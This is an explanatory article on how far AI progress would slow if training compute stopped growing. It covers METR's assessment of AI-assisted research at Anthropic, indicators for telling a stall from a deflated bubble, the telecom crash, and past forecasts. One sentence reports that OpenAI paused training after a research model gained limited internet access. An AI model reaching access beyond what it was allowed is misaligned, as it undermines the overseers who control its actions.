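Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives "effective compute". If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. With compute frozen, only the sixfold gain is left. That sounds like a quarter of the former pace, but in Ho's formula capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor. The right comparison is therefore between logarithms:

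ln 6 / ln 24 = 1.79 / 3.18 = 56 per cent

The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At 56 per cent of that rate, it would rise by about 8 points a year, so progress would slow sharply but continue.

It is reasonable, but not certain, to assume that training compute grows fourfold a year. In Ho's data, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, with 0.30 coming from better methods. Compute would have had to grow about 4.5-fold a year to supply the other 0.25. Epoch AI's article on lead times says training compute grew fivefold a year, faster than OpenAI's total stock of compute, because developers were devoting a larger share of their chips to training. The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

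| Annual growth in training compute | Annual growth in efficiency | Pace left if compute freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 6-fold | 69% |
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 47% |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 56% |
| 4-fold | 20-fold | 68% |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 53% |

Kaplan's account supports the higher percentages. He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic used to train its models. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which can be consistent with his first point because researchers use a great deal of compute to find better algorithms.

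### Better methods also need chips

Researchers have to test an idea for a better training method by training models with it and comparing the results. Many ideas fail, and some that work in a small model do nothing for a large one. The 56 per cent figure is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that researchers would keep finding improvements at the old rate even if the compute available for these tests stopped growing.

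*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, that experimental compute limits the search for better methods, and that improvements get harder to find. It follows that the exponential growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, both rates halve, and a seven-month doubling time for horizons becomes 14 months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month would then take about eight and a half years instead of a little over four.

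The main forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, the delay would be seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would have to come after the slowdown.

The evidence for this model is limited. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the historical record cannot show what happens when only compute slows. Whitfill's team also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as the theory predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. This comparison supports the link between training compute and capability, but does not test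 whether experiments lead to better methods.

In this formula, algorithmic progress continues for a while after compute is frozen, but fades at a rate that depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. The table compares steady sixfold growth in efficiency with a case in which efficiency starts growing at the same pace but rises by a fixed amount each year.

| Years after compute stops growing | Efficiency grows sixfold a year | Efficiency rises by a fixed amount |
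|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 36 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 216 | 6.4 |

In the fixed-amount case, progress over three years averages about 19 per cent of its old pace, instead of 56 per cent. Nobody knows which column is more accurate, and a fall in research compute would slow progress further in both.

Research compute could fall even if a developer kept all its chips, because a company that needed revenue might move chips from research to serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a laboratory that uses 64 per cent of its compute to improve its models and 19 per cent to serve customers. They want developers to make such a shift deliberately, for safety. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster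 and faster, by only a year. That suggests a deep cut in research compute would postpone progress without ending it, but the estimate assumes that such an explosion is coming.

Some methods also show their value only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and four times as efficient in runs 100,000 times larger. If training runs stop growing, researchers lose access to such gains. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because AI companies seem to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of their runs changes little in that time. He wants the companies to publish data that would settle the question.

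### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These forecasts leave out the possibility that AI will do much of the research itself. If AI makes researchers productive enough, they might get more from each experiment and keep up the pace of progress with fewer chips. The best outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Given all the evidence, METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

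The apparent acceleration also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Unreleased models make the acceleration clearer, but outsiders cannot test them. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

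It is also easy to mistake steady progress for acceleration. When progress was steady, Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations on average. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a break in a single index because METR had far more evidence.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for Anthropic's earlier gains, including that the company was catching up with its rivals or had made one unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI assistance explains about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most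 important parts of model training.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on what caused the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work and relies on donations, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a financial reason to welcome a report of rapid progress.

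### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra reasons that growth in training compute did not speed up, so better methods had to supply all the extra progress. With the growth rates used above, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 576-fold a year instead of 24-fold. Training compute still supplies a factor of 4, so methods have to supply a factor of 144, which is 2.8 times the old sixfold rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gets a similar 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain.

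Finding new methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, making research two to three times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks that researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but this is weak support because METR's 2025 trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be. An estimate based on code output is lower. In July, Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were producing eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If they had spent half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their total productivity would have risen by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI also writes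 longer code to do the same job, as METR's early trial suggested, the figure could be close to two.

Kwa's estimate does not rule out Cotra's. He deliberately left out help with planning, writing and analysis, and Anthropic's code output was still rising quickly when he wrote. But a tenfold gain by October would require AI to help a great deal with work other than coding, and there is little public evidence of that. If researchers had gained much less than tenfold, either progress at Anthropic accelerated by less than METR's central estimate or something other than AI assistance caused more of the acceleration.

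### Whether AI could replace the missing compute

By contrast, Google's October report found no significant speed-up. Decrypt (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", The News International, November 2026). His remark came without measurements, so Google's report is still the better evidence for the period it covers.

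Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the effect would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, suppose that every 1 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Each round of gains is smaller than the last, and together they add 11 to 25 per cent to the original improvement. On that estimate, AI amplifies the progress that people and chips produce but cannot replace them.

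Naam wrote five weeks before METR published its assessment, which points to a stronger effect, at least at Anthropic. He also said he could be wrong and that the field needed better data.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers the case of fixed compute. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces still more capable AI. Some economists expect this cycle to fail because researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. If that bottleneck were already severe, extra labour could not have doubled Anthropic's pace while its compute grew no faster than before. Davidson therefore rejects the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, but thinks a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. He leaves open whether progress would keep accelerating once AI had fully automated the research.

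Anthropic's compute was still growing during METR's assessment, so the result does not show what would happen if that growth stopped. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, that gives labour a weight of 0.55 in research speed and compute a weight of 0.45. With those weights, if a laboratory's compute had been tripling every year and then stopped growing, its research labour would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to make up for the missing experiments, and even that would not replace the larger training runs.

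AI labour also needs chips, so a laboratory that could not buy more would have to take computing power for extra agents from its experiments or its customers. The same chips could still do more work each year as the computing power needed per task fell.

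## Evidence that would tell a stalled field from a deflated bubble

Share prices and spending plans alone cannot show whether AI technology has stalled. Test results, sales and research jobs can help if observers decide in advance what each outcome would look like and how long to wait for it.

### What each outcome predicts

The waiting times in this table are rough judgements, based on how quickly each figure has moved in the past.

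| Indicator | Stall, with money still flowing | Bubble deflates, progress continues | Full winter | How long to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on new, unsaturated tests | Flat, well below the maximum | Keep rising, perhaps more slowly after a year or two | Flat, with few new models | 1 year |
| Unaided success on real work | Levels off after a delay | Keeps rising | Levels off | 1 year, with the same mix of tasks |
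| Cost at fixed capability | Falls, then levels off | Keeps falling | Falls slowly | 2 years |
| Pretraining loss | Flat, even in larger runs | Keeps falling, perhaps more slowly | Flat, with few large runs | 2 to 3 years |
| Paid use | Grows for some time, then levels off | Quantity grows, but revenue may fall | Falls as customers cancel | 2 years |
| Research hiring | Holds up while the money lasts | Falls at weak companies, then recovers | Falls for years | 3 years |
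| Capital expenditure | Holds up until investors lose patience | Falls sharply | Falls sharply and stays low | 2 years for a fall, 5 or more for a winter |

Test scores and success on real work are the best evidence for telling a stall from a deflated bubble. GPT-5 scored only about 1.5 points below the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by about 14 points a year, though many people took the model as a sign that progress had stalled. A year-long stall would leave a gap of about 14 points, far too large to explain by the timing of one release.

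Success on real work would reflect a stall more slowly, because even if models stopped improving, users would keep learning to write clearer instructions and companies would keep rebuilding their software around existing models.

A fall in the cost of running a model fits all three outcomes at first, because engineers may keep finding savings after they can no longer make models better. Prices are a poor guide to cost in a slump. A developer short of customers may sell at a loss, and the new owner of a bankrupt data centre may rent out its chips for little more than the price of the electricity. The amount of computation needed to reach a given score is a better measure, though developers rarely publish it.

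A flat pretraining loss is evidence of a stall only if it lasts a long time and test scores are flat too. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved for almost three years after GPT-4, while reinforcement learning made the models much more capable.

Paid use, hiring and capital expenditure are lagging indicators that mostly show what customers and investors believe. Capital expenditure can keep rising for a year after the reason for it has gone. Hiring is more useful than the other two for telling a winter from a deflated bubble, because when students avoid a field, it is short of researchers for years.

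Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that research, hype, deployment and economic change each move at their own pace, and that many people wrongly assume they all move together.

### The telecom crash of 2000 to 2002

The internet bubble is a good test case because its outcome is well known. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not set a new record until 2015. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the companies' spending on fibre at more than $90 billion in four years and their debts at $650 billion.

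Spending on telecom equipment grew 17 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000 and fell 24 per cent in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Spending in 2001 was still about two-thirds higher than in 1995, but suppliers had prepared for much more. JDS Uniphase, which made network components, lost $56 billion in a year, a corporate record at the time. Corning, the largest maker of fibre, idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002).

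Estimates of how much fibre was idle varied widely. The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that only 2.6 per cent was in use. A study by the consultancy TeleChoice, described in Channel Futures (2001), looked at 22 routes between American cities and found that operators had lit about 150 of the average 690 fibres, or 22 per cent, so even on this higher estimate nearly four-fifths of the fibre was dark. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, a fibre maker objected that the gloomy figures were misleading because operators lay spare fibre on purpose, to avoid digging up the street again.

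The excess arose because companies laid more fibre while new equipment sent many colours of light down each strand, allowing it to carry far more data. The table combines figures from *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) with the finding in *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) that traffic was roughly doubling each year.

| United States, end of 1997 to end of 2001 | Growth |
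|---|---|
| Miles of long-distance fibre | 5-fold |
| Capacity of each fibre | 100-fold |
| Potential capacity | 500-fold |
| Internet traffic, doubling every year | 16-fold |
| Internet traffic, if it had doubled every four months | 4,096-fold |

Many investors believed the last row. Traffic really had doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but its growth then slowed. If that pace had continued, a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small. Andrew Odlyzko, who had moved from AT&T to the University of Minnesota, blamed the crash on the assumption that it had continued, along with badly directed investment and naive expectations about how fast society would change.

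Internet traffic kept growing through the crash. Another of Odlyzko's papers, *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003), found that traffic had nearly doubled each year since 1997 and was still growing at close to that rate. Investment took years to return. An article in Communications of the ACM reports more than 60 telecom bankruptcies and comparatively little fibre laid for most of the following decade. American fibre installations in 2011 were the largest since 2000.

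Falling prices could keep revenue from growing as fast as use. The yearly lease on a line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in early 2000 to $200,000 about two years later, and long-distance leases fell by 70 per cent on average, according to Light Reading. If traffic quadruples in two years while prices fall 70 per cent, sellers carry four times as much data for only 1.2 times the revenue. If prices fall as steeply as they did between Los Angeles and New York, revenue drops by more than half. An observer of AI should therefore measure both how much work customers give to models and how much they pay for it.

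By the indicators in the table, the internet in 2002 was a deflated bubble. Share prices, equipment spending and jobs had collapsed, but traffic was growing quickly and data had become cheaper to send. The parallel with AI is imperfect because traffic measures how much people use a technology, not how fast engineers improve it, so the internet's recovery is stronger evidence that demand can survive a crash than that research can.

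### The contrast with 1987

Customers and investors both left when the expert-systems boom ended. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies, reports that attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. The study treats this as the only time money and people left AI together. Even then, the signs of decline did not all have the same cause, since cheaper general-purpose computers ruined the Lisp machine makers.

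In a much later and milder case, private investment in AI worldwide fell by 28 per cent between 2021 and 2023, from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion, before rising to $344.7 billion in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the technology's larger advances, at the low point in 2023, so falling investment did not mean the technology was in decline.

### Perez on crashes and wide use

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known general account of why a crash might come before a technology's widest use. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanised cotton mills to computing. In the first phase of each, which she calls installation, financiers back many competing companies and pay for new infrastructure. Speculation pushes prices higher than the companies' earnings can justify, and a crash follows. Governments and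 businesses then change their rules and habits. In the second phase, deployment, established producers take the lead from financiers and the technology spreads through the economy.

The telecom crash and Britain's railway mania both fit this order well. Perez also explains why the new phase does not begin automatically. Cheap infrastructure may be available at once, but laws, skills and company organisation take longer to adapt.

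Economic historians have long doubted such theories. Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued in 1984, before Perez's book, that anyone who attributes long economic waves to technology must show what causes them, why they last as long as they do and why they recur. Five cases are hardly enough to show this. Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one turning point, and a theory that allows such adjustments is hard to test against dates. Her cases are also technologies that succeeded. Expert systems had a boom and a crash too, but most companies that tried them never made them part of ordinary business.

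The theory is even harder to apply to AI. In a 2024 article, *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez placed AI within the computing revolution that began in 1971, rather than in a new one. On that view, the revolution has already had its great crash, and a fall in AI shares in 2026 does not mean a golden age will follow.

### Signals that mislead

A test can make progress look slow when models are close to its maximum score. The AI Futures Project expected the best model to score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The actual figure was 74.5 per cent, and the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) called progress on the test surprisingly slow. Over the same period, the length of software tasks that agents could finish grew quickly.

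Progress can look just as slow at the bottom of a scale. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he had missed that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large an advance as one from 10 to 20. In the formula behind the Epoch index, the same improvement in capability would raise one score from 2 to 4 per cent, another from 50 to 67, and a third from 90 to 95. Observers should use tests on which the best models score somewhere in the middle, and replace them as scores rise.

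Public scores can also mislead when a developer keeps its best model for internal use. They stay flat until the next release and then jump, so outsiders may report a stall and then an acceleration even though progress was steady. Dating models by when their training finished, rather than when they were released, would remove much of this distortion. But developers choose which internal results to publish, and redactions make those results hard to check, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

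Developers have also begun to delay work on purpose. OpenAI said in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

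These delays are too short to look like a stall to anyone who watches for a year. At 14 points a year, six weeks of lost progress would hold the index back by about 1.6 points, and OpenAI's pause would hold it back by less than half a point. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic's decision to hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve could cause a larger distortion, because that pause has no fixed end.

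A company that had run out of ideas could also describe its lack of progress as caution. If it resumes training with more computation after a pause and the next model is no better, that would show its progress had stalled.

### How past forecasts turned out

Past forecasts show which indicators people tend to misjudge. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecasts for the end of the year were a 24-hour time horizon, an Epoch index score of 169, and $110 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By 5 March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, half her figure with ten months left in the year, and she thought her time-horizon forecast was much too low. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The Epoch index had passed her forecast by November, when it reached 174.

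For 2025, she had instead overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, but she underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion when the companies made $30.5 billion on the same annualized measure.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but well short of the fastest forecasts. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 per cent.

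He was right about 2025, but his forecast of a doubling about every 170 days proved too slow. At that pace, the horizon would have grown from 3.6 hours for GPT-5, by METR's later estimate, to about 18 hours by September 2026. Reports put the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released that month, at about a working week, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group graded its own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though revenue was slightly ahead. Agents' time horizons grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the original graph, which contained an error, but at 104 per cent of the pace in the underlying model.

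By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The scenario did not reach that level until five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given such an early speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. The calculation needs caution because it rests on one company and on evidence that outsiders cannot see. At the lower end of METR's range, any lead over the scenario would be smaller or absent.

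Todd finds that most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, did worse than AI experts. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and national income by now.

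The Huxiu study seems to contradict this. It found that people who promised AI advances by a certain year met their deadlines only about 10 per cent of the time. Its largest category is self-driving cars, and Elon Musk alone made 78 of its 239 promises. Many of the people it tracked were raising money for products that had to work safely in the physical world. Todd scored predictions about benchmarks and revenue, where developers do not have to wait for regulators or factories, so neither record is a fair guide to the other kind of forecast.

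Musk was also wrong about software when he guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026) notes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk now expects superhuman performance on anything digital by the end of 2027, and twice ignored Marcus's offer of a million-dollar bet.

Sceptics have done best when predicting that such deadlines would be missed. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, written in December 2025, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including that agents would remain unreliable. He also expected 2025 to be remembered as the year the bubble peaked. The Nasdaq's record close came in October 2026, but he had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the prediction hard to score. He was wrong about mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus dismissed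 a July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in the field by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, as "pure fantasy".

Predictions of collapse have a weaker record. In January 2024 Brooks warned that another AI winter may be "just around the corner" (Hiltzik, 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*). Private investment in AI more than tripled over the next two years. But Brooks had said "may" and named no date, and his dated predictions from 2018, mostly about cars, robots and spaceflight, have held up much better. Ed Zitron said in a November 2024 talk that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked the accounts and found that Meta's revenue grew 22 per cent in 2025 and 30 per cent in the first half of 2026.

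Some forecasters distinguished a market correction from a slowdown in the technology. At the start of 2026, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* expected the bubble to deflate or pop during the year. In *2026 Predictions*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI also expected a correction, but he predicted that it would neither stop progress at the leading laboratories nor start a winter. The fall in chip shares that autumn fits the first part of his forecast. Nobody can judge the part about a winter for several years, because one bad season for investors is too short to count as a winter.
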